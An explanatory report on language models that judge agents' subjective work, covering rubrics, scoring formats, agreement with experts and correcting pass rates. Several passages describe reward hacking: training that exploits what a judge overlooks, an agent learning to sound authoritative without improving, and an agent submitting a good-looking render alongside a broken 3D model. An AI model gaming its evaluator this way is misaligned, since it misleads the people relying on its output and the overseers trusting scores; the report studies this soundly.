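# Language models as judges of agents' subjective work: feedback for self-correction and its reliability

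## Why a language model is asked to grade an agent's work

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or code. Companies now give agents a good deal of office work, such as legal memos, slide decks and marketing copy. No mechanical test can determine whether most of this work is good enough, so developers have turned to a second language model that reads the agent's output, scores it and often lists what to fix. This second model is usually called a judge, though some researchers call it a grader, evaluator or verifier.

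Suppose a manufacturer asks its law firm whether it may leave a supply contract early. An agent at the firm reads the contract and two years of correspondence, then drafts a three-page client memo. Normally a senior colleague would review the draft. Part of that review is mechanical, such as checking that the notice period in the memo matches the one in the contract. But most of it involves questions like whether the memo answers what the client asked, or whether it presents a disputed reading of a clause as settled law. Two good lawyers could disagree on either point, and no test could prove one of them wrong. Writing the memo is therefore a subjective task, meaning that the quality of the result is a matter of human judgment.

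Code and arithmetic, by contrast, can be checked against known answers. If the same client wants a small program that calculates interest on late payments, the firm can test it on ten invoices whose correct interest it already knows. The result is the same whoever runs the test. The program could pass all ten cases and still fail on an eleventh, but nobody would dispute what the eleventh answer should have been. An agent that writes code can run the tests, read the errors and try again without human help, while an agent that writes memos has no comparable test.

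### Why fixed tests fail on open-ended work

Before language models could judge text, researchers mostly scored it by comparing it with a reference answer written by a person. The simplest comparison checks whether the two match exactly, which works for a date or a multiple-choice letter. The standard measures for longer text were BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

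Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a draft by how closely its wording matches a reference, so they can misjudge whether its advice is right. If the reference memo reads "The client may terminate on ninety days' notice", a draft that reads "The client may not terminate on ninety days' notice" contains every word of it but gives the opposite advice. "You can leave this agreement if you give a 90-day warning" gives the right advice but shares no words with the reference. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that these metrics also often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity, which are much of what a senior colleague looks for.

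Measures that compare meaning instead of words would give the paraphrase a fair score, but the deeper problem is that the memo has no single right version. Another lawyer might open with the commercial risk and advise renegotiating before any notice goes out, and that memo might serve the client better than the reference would. Similarity to the reference is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a memo that takes a different approach.

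Hand-written rules can miss what makes open-ended work good. A script can check a memo's length or search it for a clause number, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered it extremely challenging to write a program that assesses open-ended answers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from paid freelance projects and at first tried a rubric, a written list of criteria, for each project. They found that a deliverable, particularly in design, could satisfy the rubric and still fail professional standards. They eventually had people compare whole deliverables instead.

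### The case for a model judge

Experts don't have time to grade everything that agents produce. If the firm's agents draft forty memos a week and take each one through five versions, a senior colleague who spends twenty minutes on each version would need about 67 hours a week to read them all. Training a model can take many thousands of graded outputs, far more than the firm's partners could read. A language model judge grades a three-page memo in seconds, at any hour. *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a recipe that OpenAI published for retraining agents, recommends using such judges during development because their feedback is fast and takes none of the experts' time.

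The firm can also write the standard in ordinary language. Its rubric might require that the memo give its recommendation in the first paragraph, flag any clause whose meaning the supplier could contest, and be clear to a reader who is not a lawyer. Nobody has to turn that last requirement into code, and if the firm changes its house style, it edits a sentence. Anthropic now sells this arrangement as a product feature and recommends it for subjective qualities such as brand voice (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

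A language model can also criticize the work it grades. Li and colleagues distinguish between a judge's result, its explanation of that result, and its feedback, meaning suggestions for improving the work. For the client memo, the result might be 6 out of 10, and the explanation might be that the draft treats clause 14 as settled when the supplier could read it differently. The feedback might be to add a paragraph on the supplier's reading and move the recommendation to the top. A score is enough for choosing between two drafts, but an agent that has to improve a draft needs feedback, which a failed string match doesn't provide.

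Early feedback of this kind was rough. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two chatbots' answers to a question about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. It correctly faulted one answer for repetition and a lack of clear examples, but then advised giving relevant, clear and accurate examples, which would fit almost any weak answer.

Running a second model costs more than letting the agent check its own memo, but agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output and rarely look at it critically, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that helped build the Remote Labor Index. For the tests it published in July 2026 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center added a separate critic that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

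All of this assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. That is plausible for text, since a model that could not write a first-rate memo may still detect that a draft never answers the client's question. The assumption can fail badly when the judge has to work with the same tools as the agent. One Remote Labor Index project required a floor plan and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model without textures. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, as the Center for AI Safety points out, but current agents are weakest at operating professional software. Even with text, a judge that reads the memo without checking the contract cannot tell that the notice period is wrong.

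### The first evidence that judges agree with people

The practice gained much of its acceptance through a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, reasoning and maths. Six chatbots answered the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and voted for the better one or for a tie, casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the same pairs.

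When both voters picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. On another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other because its choices were close to the majority view, while any one person sometimes departs from it.

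However, the 85% covers only comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner, which were 859 of the 1,343 on the opening questions. With ties counted, including cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time. People agreed with each other 63% of the time, and chance agreement would be 33%. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 66% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. These results can fairly be read as showing that GPT-4 was about as consistent with people as people were with each other, which was striking for 2023, but they don't support the claim that it was better than people.

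Agreement approached 100% when one chatbot was much stronger than the other and dropped to about 70% when they were close in strength, even with ties left out. This result matters more than the headline one for self-correction, in which an agent revises its own work in response to feedback without a human in between, because an agent's fourth and fifth drafts of the same memo are likely to be close in quality.

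When people's votes differed from GPT-4's choice, Zheng and colleagues also showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed to something they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive. The results fit either explanation.

The 2023 experiment showed that a strong judge could stand in for educated non-specialists comparing chat answers. Nobody in it had to decide whether an answer was fit to send to a paying client, and judges match specialists less closely on professional work. The Center for AI Safety cites an automated grader of OpenAI's that agreed with industry experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The judge score is whatever the judge reports, while true quality is what careful human experts would say of the same work. When the two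 differ, the judge may accept bad work (a false pass), as with the client memo that had the wrong notice period and scored 9 out of 10, or reject good work (a false fail).

### How much agent work still falls short

Grading agents' work matters mainly because agents often make mistakes. The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of how often, because people grade it. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

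In October 2025, 2.5% of the best agent's attempts would have satisfied the client. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's tests. Anthropic released its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the new model at 41.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The best score rose sixteenfold in just over a year, but nearly three in five of the best agent's attempts would still not satisfy the client.

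The index covers a wide range of freelance work, with a large share of design, video, audio and 3D modelling, and Mazeika and colleagues say that models already did relatively well at software, research and writing. A client memo would therefore probably pass more than 41% of the time. The evaluators' agreement with one another, above 94%, is less impressive than it sounds, because when nearly every deliverable fails, as in 2025, two people who rejected almost everything would agree at about that rate by chance.

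Evidence from work more like the law firm's supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the group's standard for employees.

### Where a judge's verdict acts

A verdict is useful only if something changes because of it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything wrapped around the model: its memory, tools, workflow and instructions. They write each step of improvement as

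X(k+1) = I( X(k) ; Φ(k) )

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, I is the mechanism that turns feedback into a change, and k counts the rounds. The judge's verdict on the client memo is a Φ. What it does depends on X.

If X is the memo, the agent rewrites the draft and the effect ends with that task. The firm may keep the better memo, but Liu and colleagues insist that the agent itself has not improved and will bury the recommendation again for the next client. If the judge wrongly passes a draft, one client gets a bad memo. Such false passes are probably common. Fable 5's deliverables in the July tests had all been through the Center for AI Safety's critic, which requested revisions until it passed the work or the budget ran out, and people still rejected 84% of them.

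X can also be the agent's prompt or its memory. For example, after a month of low marks for burying recommendations in its memos, an agent might be given a standing instruction to put the recommendation first. That instruction then applies to every later memo, for every client, until someone removes it. This is a self-improving loop, a repeated cycle in which a judge's scores determine lasting changes to the agent. In OpenAI's recipe, Kwatra and colleagues replace the old version of an agent once a new one scores above a set threshold. If the judge wrongly rewards length, an instruction to write at length gets added in the same way. A person can find such an instruction in the prompt and delete it.

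The longest-lasting changes are to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The judge's score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The changes stay with the model wherever it is used, including on tasks unrelated to memos. Because training involves so many attempts, it can also reinforce outputs that exploit what the judge overlooks, raising the score without improving true quality. Researchers call this reward hacking. The developer can't delete a habit such as writing at length from the weights as it could delete a written instruction. Its main remedies are to go back to an earlier version of the model or to train again.

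## How a judge turns a subjective standard into a score

A judge produces a score the same way whether the score is used to change a memo, a prompt or a model's weights. The developer writes a prompt containing the rubric, the agent's work and any background material. The judge replies with an explanation and one or more verdicts. A few lines of conventional code then turn the verdicts into a final score and compare it with a threshold.

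Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for its commercial judge, describes a typical arrangement. The customer supplies a rubric as a text document. The judge reads the agent's finished work in a separate context window (a fresh conversation), so that the agent's choices along the way don't influence the judge. It assesses each criterion independently and explains which passed or failed. It then reports that the work is satisfactory, that it needs revision, or that the rubric doesn't fit the task at all.

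### Writing the standard down

Anthropic recommends rubric criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because vague criteria produce noisy scores. Its sample rubric, for a spreadsheet that values a company from forecast cash flows, requires five years of historical revenue and a separate sheet for key assumptions, which a script could almost check. But it also requires that growth assumptions be "explicitly stated and reasonable", and two analysts could easily disagree about what is reasonable. Rewording a rubric for subjective work can't remove such disagreement, but it can confine it to a few lines.

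Examples of graded work often help more than extra definitions. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on student essays and on answers to written instructions. The judges tended to agree more with human raters when given context and three graded examples (one strong, one middling, one weak), and less when the criteria became more complex. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the items in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

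The effect also depended on the judge. On one set of essays, adding context and examples raised tau for word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.51 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A firm that switches judges should therefore test its rubric again.

### Forms of verdict

The simplest verdict is a single score for the whole piece of work. It is easy to produce, but a well-organised memo with the wrong notice period and a correct memo that is hard to read could both get a 7 out of 10.

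The judge can instead compare two outputs and choose the better one, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. This avoids the question of what a 7 means and works well for choosing between two drafts. However, the better draft may still not be fit to send, and comparing every pair of five drafts takes ten comparisons.

Many recent systems instead ask the judge for a pass or fail on each criterion. The judge then answers smaller questions, the agent gets a list of what failed, and the developer can check each of the judge's decisions against an expert's. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, model judges and experts marked whether each criterion was present in answers to 101 tasks. One of the judges, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

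The scoring format largely determines how finely a judge can distinguish between outputs. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared scoring formats across three judges and found that the format accounted for 97–99% of the variation in features such as how often two answers tied and how many points on the scale the judge used. The choice of judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Ties are a practical problem because the system picks at random between drafts that share the top score. The choice of judge mattered more for agreement with the reference, but nearly all of that effect came from one weak judge.

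A developer with access to the model's probabilities can break many ties. Huynh and colleagues averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability, instead of using the single score the judge wrote. If the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the final score is 7.4.

### From verdicts to a number

Pass/fail verdicts still have to become one number before the code can apply a threshold. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formula for doing this. They use it to train models, but the same arithmetic works for a single memo. Each criterion k has a weight w(k), which is positive for something the work should contain and negative for something it should not. The judge returns g(k) = 1 if it finds that the criterion holds and g(k) = 0 if it doesn't. The score is

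score = [ Σ w(k) · g(k) over positive weights + Σ |w(k)| · (1 − g(k)) over negative weights ] / Σ |w(k)| over all weights

The work gets points for each good property it has and each bad property it lacks. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the law firm adds one negative criterion to its rubric for the client memo. The agent's draft opens with a clear recommendation and flags the disputed clause, but it is full of legal jargon. It also assures the client that the supplier will refund a deposit, though the contract does not require the supplier to do so.

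| Criterion | Weight | True verdict | Points, correct judge | Points, judge that misses the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its recommendation in the first paragraph | +5 | Met | 5 | 5 |
| Flags clauses whose meaning the supplier could contest | +3 | Met | 3 | 3 |
| Is clear to a reader who is not a lawyer | +2 | Not met | 0 | 0 |
| Promises something outside the contract | −4 | Present | 0 | 4 |
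| Score | | | 8/14 = 0.57 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

If the firm accepts memos that score at least 0.8, one wrong verdict out of four turns a clear rejection into a false pass.

Weights and thresholds interact, so it helps to score other combinations of met and unmet criteria before using such a rubric. A memo that contains a promise can earn at most 10/14, or 0.71, so a promise alone is enough to fail it at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.7. At 0.8, a memo that fails only on clarity passes with 0.86, while one that fails only to flag contestable clauses scores 0.79 and does not pass. Clarity is therefore the only criterion a memo can miss and still pass, which may not be what the firm intended. A blank page would score 0.29 because it contains no promise.

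Pass/fail verdicts also leave no room for a criterion that the work only partly meets. Mahmoud and colleagues studied 53,447 cases from training runs. In each case, a judge had credited a criterion that three stronger judges from different developers all rejected. In 36% of the cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In another 35%, it overlooked a missing reason or qualification, or credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific point.

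The judges' most common error, at 33%, was to pass a criterion of the form "A and B" when the answer contained only one of them. The models in these runs were being trained to raise the judge's scores, so ordinary work might produce a different mix of errors, but the proportions were nearly the same for a weak judge and a strong one. The obvious precaution is to split compound criteria, so that "stated and reasonable" in Anthropic's sample would become two separate criteria.

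### What the judge has to see

A judge could miss the promised refund through carelessness or because nobody gave it the contract. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much access to the source material matters by giving the same judge the same instructions with and without it. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't contain enough information. Without the passages, the judge found no fault with this cautious, well-written answer in any of three runs. When given the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them included a price range per square foot.

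Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge catches and the share of supported claims that it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it scored lower than the weakest judge did with the document. For this kind of checking, a firm should spend money on giving the judge the contract before it pays for a better judge.

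The judge can work from excerpts. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues supplied only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, against 92.7% with the full text, though its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Supplying the wrong source did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 per error-free answer with no source to 20.9. The law firm could therefore retrieve the relevant clauses and emails for each statement in the memo, provided its search doesn't miss an amendment or pull in another client's contract.

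Company policy helps the judge avoid false alarms. On the same 166 answers, an explicit list of requirements did most to prevent them, removing about 3.6 per error-free answer, while access to the source accounted for the judge's whole gain in errors found. A policy rule such as "never describe a disputed reading as settled" belongs in that list. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge prompts have no section for the policy an agent was supposed to follow, so the developer has to add one.

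Some claims can't be checked without a record of the agent's steps. If the memo states that two years of correspondence contain no waiver of the notice period, the judge can't confirm it from a few relevant emails. With a log showing that the agent opened 40 of 310 emails, the judge could at least tell that the claim has no proper basis. Providing a log seems to conflict with Anthropic's decision to keep the judge away from the agent's working conversation. A reasonable compromise would be to give the judge a list of the files opened and the results returned, without the agent's arguments for its own choices. The case for including logs rests on reasoning, because Kumar and colleagues didn't test them.

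Giving a judge a reference answer can make it less accurate when good answers differ. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct, human-written summary alongside the news article it was using to check other summaries, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%, probably because good summaries select different facts and the judge treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported. On questions with one correct answer, the reference helped, and the judge scored 0.919 with the answer compared with 0.852 with the background text.

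*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a more favourable result for open-ended work. Across 11 judges, a strong reference answer raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 79.1%. The two findings are compatible if a reference helps a judge recognise overall quality but misleads it about which individual statements have support. A judge could then use a partner's best memo as an example of the firm's standard, but would need the contract itself to check what the contract requires.

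### Where the explanation goes

Besides giving the agent feedback, a judge's explanation can help a developer spot when the judge has misread the work, and writing it can make the verdict more accurate. In the test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by half a percentage point.

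It may also matter whether the judge writes its explanation before or after the score. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the score can take the explanation into account only if the explanation comes first. An explanation that comes later can only justify the score already written.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried to improve a judge that rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities that call for judgment, such as readability and robustness. The judge tended to be too generous, so Wahi first tightened its rubric, then added rules that capped the score when certain defects were present and made the judge verify its reasoning step by step. In the last round, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and moved the judge's explanation ahead of the score.

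| Round | Change | Exact agreement with the reference score | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
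| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve exact agreement. Changing the explanation's position in the output then raised it from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi interprets this to mean that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but not a fixed output order.

The numbers behind this are small. In repositories, the last round raised the judge's exact matches from 23 to 28, but the original rubric had already reached 25. Wahi ran each version once, using models from a single family. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so most of the experiment measured agreement with another model. The drop in average error is somewhat more persuasive because it also reflects near misses.

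Requiring an explanation before the verdict may not always help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried six versions of the instructions for judging medical conversations, and the version with this requirement produced the least agreement with physicians. That version differed from the others in more than the order, so the finding doesn't refute Wahi's result. A developer should still test the change before relying on it, since the test is inexpensive.

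Wahi's judge also looked much better on the cases used to tune it, so those results were a poor guide to how it would do on new work. It matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories in the tuning set, but the same prompt matched on only 51.9% of all 54. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched on only 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to the particular cases in the tuning set. The change from engineers' reference scores to a model's could also explain part of it.

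### Tuning a judge on experts' corrections

Clarifying a rubric can make judges more consistent with one another without making them measurably more accurate. Han and Kim tested this with five judges from three companies. They found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had a language model clarify them, which requires no experts. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change. On the medical conversations and a set of chatbot dialogues, agreement among the judges didn't clearly improve.

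Human ratings can improve accuracy, but they usually come without reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct those reasons for writing that people had already rated, including stories, essays, translations and chatbot answers. They had a reasoning model write 16 assessments of each piece and kept the first whose score matched the human rating. The reasoning in that assessment may still differ from the rater's.

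They first used these explanations to train a small judge to write an explanation and then a score. Its average Kendall's tau with human ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the scores alone gave a tau of 0.191, so the gain came from the explanations. But on one task, rating how engaging a story was, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

For commercial models, whose weights a customer can't change, Zhang and colleagues had a language model use the explanations to write a more detailed rubric. Average tau across four large judges rose from 0.316 to 0.361. In one case, human raters had given a story 2 out of 5 for complexity, while Claude gave it 1 and DeepSeek gave it 3. With the new rubric, both judges first listed the story's elements, then considered how well it developed them, and both gave it 2.

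These gains are real but modest, and the judges' rankings still differed greatly from the human ones. Not all the raters were experts, since crowd workers rated the stories. Zhang and colleagues also dropped items whose raters disagreed sharply, which excludes some of the cases where a law firm would most want help.

A tuned judge can also become less accurate when the work it scores changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had judges rate 500 turns of online-shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and retuned the judges' prompts at intervals using human scores. Partway through, they abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring conversations. In one set of runs with Google's Gemma 4, regularly rewriting the rubric had cut the average error to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, 59% below an untuned judge's. Just after the change, the error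 rose to 1.04, 11% worse than the untuned judge. It fell to 0.59 after more retuning.

Adding well-chosen examples of scored conversations to the prompt, without changing the rubric, gave steadier results with Gemma, and the error stayed between 0.53 and 0.57. With a small OpenAI model, however, a similar method improved on the untuned judge by only 8% overall, so examples aren't a dependable substitute for a better rubric.

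Retuning as soon as errors rose worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule. With the OpenAI judge, it lowered the rewritten rubric's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. But Kleinkop and colleagues supplied a human score for every turn immediately. A law firm whose partners correct three memos a week would need almost seven weeks to collect the 20 scores that this trigger used.

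## How closely judges agree with human experts

The law firm can measure its judge's accuracy only by comparing it with people. Senior colleagues grade a sample of the agent's memos without seeing the judge's verdicts, and someone counts how often their grades match those verdicts. The same judge can look excellent or poor depending on what the firm counts.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the partners grade 100 memos and find 40 fit to send. The judge passes 90% of those 40 and 20% of the other 60.

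| | Partners: good | Partners: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge and the partners give the same verdict on 36 + 48 = 84 memos, so their percentage agreement is 84%. Some of those matches are due to chance. A judge that failed every memo without reading it would still agree with the partners on 60% of them.

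Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky matches. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passes 48% of memos and the partners pass 40%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.48 × 0.40 = 19.2% of memos and both would fail 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%, which makes chance agreement 50.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.68. The judge that fails everything gets a kappa of 0.

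Neither number shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. It passes 20% of the bad memos (its false-pass rate) and fails 10% of the good ones (its false-fail rate). A partner who receives only the memos that passed will care more that 12 of those 48, or one in four, are bad. Some papers instead report false passes as a share of all verdicts, which would be 12% here, so the denominator is worth checking.

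The share of passes that are false depends on the agent as well as the judge. If only 10 of the 100 memos were good, the same judge would pass 9 good memos and 18 bad ones, so two-thirds of its passes would be false. Percentage agreement would fall only from 84% to 81%, but kappa would drop to 0.40. The judge that fails everything would now agree with the partners 90% of the time, a higher percentage than this judge's.

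*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions written by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. The judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because there are three possible verdicts, including a tie. But at that level of chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, the percentages leave out ties and the kappas include them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted.

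### Recovering the true pass rate

In the example, the judge passes 48% of the memos although only 40% are good. If the firm knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the first number to the second. Passes come from good memos that the judge rightly accepts and bad ones that it wrongly accepts:

observed pass rate = true-pass rate × share good + false-pass rate × (1 − share good)

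Solving for the share of good memos gives

share good = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) = (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

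Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected rate is too high when most of the work is bad and too low when most of it is good. For the firm's judge, wrongly passed and wrongly failed memos cancel out when two-thirds of the memos are good. The uncorrected rate also understates improvement. If the share of good memos rose from 40% to 60%, the judge's pass rate would rise only from 48% to 62%.

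The firm has to estimate the error rates from memos that its partners have graded, and Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty this adds. The judge can easily read more memos, but beyond some point only more expert grades make the estimate more precise. By their formula, if the partners have graded 100 good and 100 bad memos, the 95% interval around the 40% estimate runs from about 32% to 47%, however many memos the judge reads. With 25 of each, it runs from about 22% to 55%.

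Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good memos and ten bad ones, then choosing the mix that narrows the interval most. For this judge, the partners should grade about two bad memos for every good one, because the false-pass rate adds more uncertainty.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely distinguish good work from bad. The formula divides by the gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates, so a smaller gap magnifies errors in the inputs more. The gap is 0.70 here. The three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested had gaps of 0.55 to 0.59 when they were given the source document, but only 0.13 to 0.17 when they weren't. At those lower values, an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate shifts the estimate by about six to eight points.

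The error rates must also come from the same kind of work that the judge is grading. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still holds when the proportion of good work changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether a piece is good. That condition can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers to biology questions from two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Measured against the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen.

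Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The gap between their true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. In their raw scores, Gemma was about 12 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, which made this wrong result look more certain. Gemma's deficit grew to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither confidence interval included zero.

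An agent that adapts to its judge can cause the same problem over time. Suppose the firm's agent learns to write memos that sound more authoritative but are no better, and the judge's false-pass rate rises from 20% to 50%. The judge now passes 66% of memos. If the firm applies the old error rates, it gets (0.66 − 0.20) / 0.70, which is also 66%, and concludes that quality has risen by 26 points when it hasn't changed. The firm can discover this only by having partners grade some of the new memos.

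Fiedler found that PPI++ worked better because it uses fresh expert grades for each model. It starts with the share of a sample of that model's work that experts passed. It then adjusts this figure according to whether the judge passes more or less of the remaining work than of the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate depends mainly on the experts' grades. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points instead of the actual 4.8. On maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, its intervals included the true difference, while the correction with shared error rates gave Qwen a false lead.

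### Agreement on professional work

An early test found that GPT-4 agreed with specialists only 60–68% of the time. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two chatbots' answers to 25 questions in their own field, and had GPT-4 compare the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. When told to act as an expert, it agreed 68% and 64% of the time, a gain equivalent to one question in each field. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

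The explanations that the experts and GPT-4 gave for their choices suggest what caused the difference. The experts objected to misleading or harmful advice that GPT-4 overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts wanted answers a patient could easily understand. The study used a judge from 2023, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

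OpenAI trained a judge to imitate industry professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested it on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. Experts in each occupation compared the deliverables without being told who or what had produced them, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the judge as a faster and cheaper option but do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

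Results on business tasks are similar. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared human graders, who wrote their own rubrics and scored answers independently, with a judge that scored the same answers using an automatically generated rubric. The judge's score was within ten percentage points of a person's in 40% of cases, while two people's scores were that close in 46.7%. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.54, where 1 would mean that they ranked the answers in the same order.

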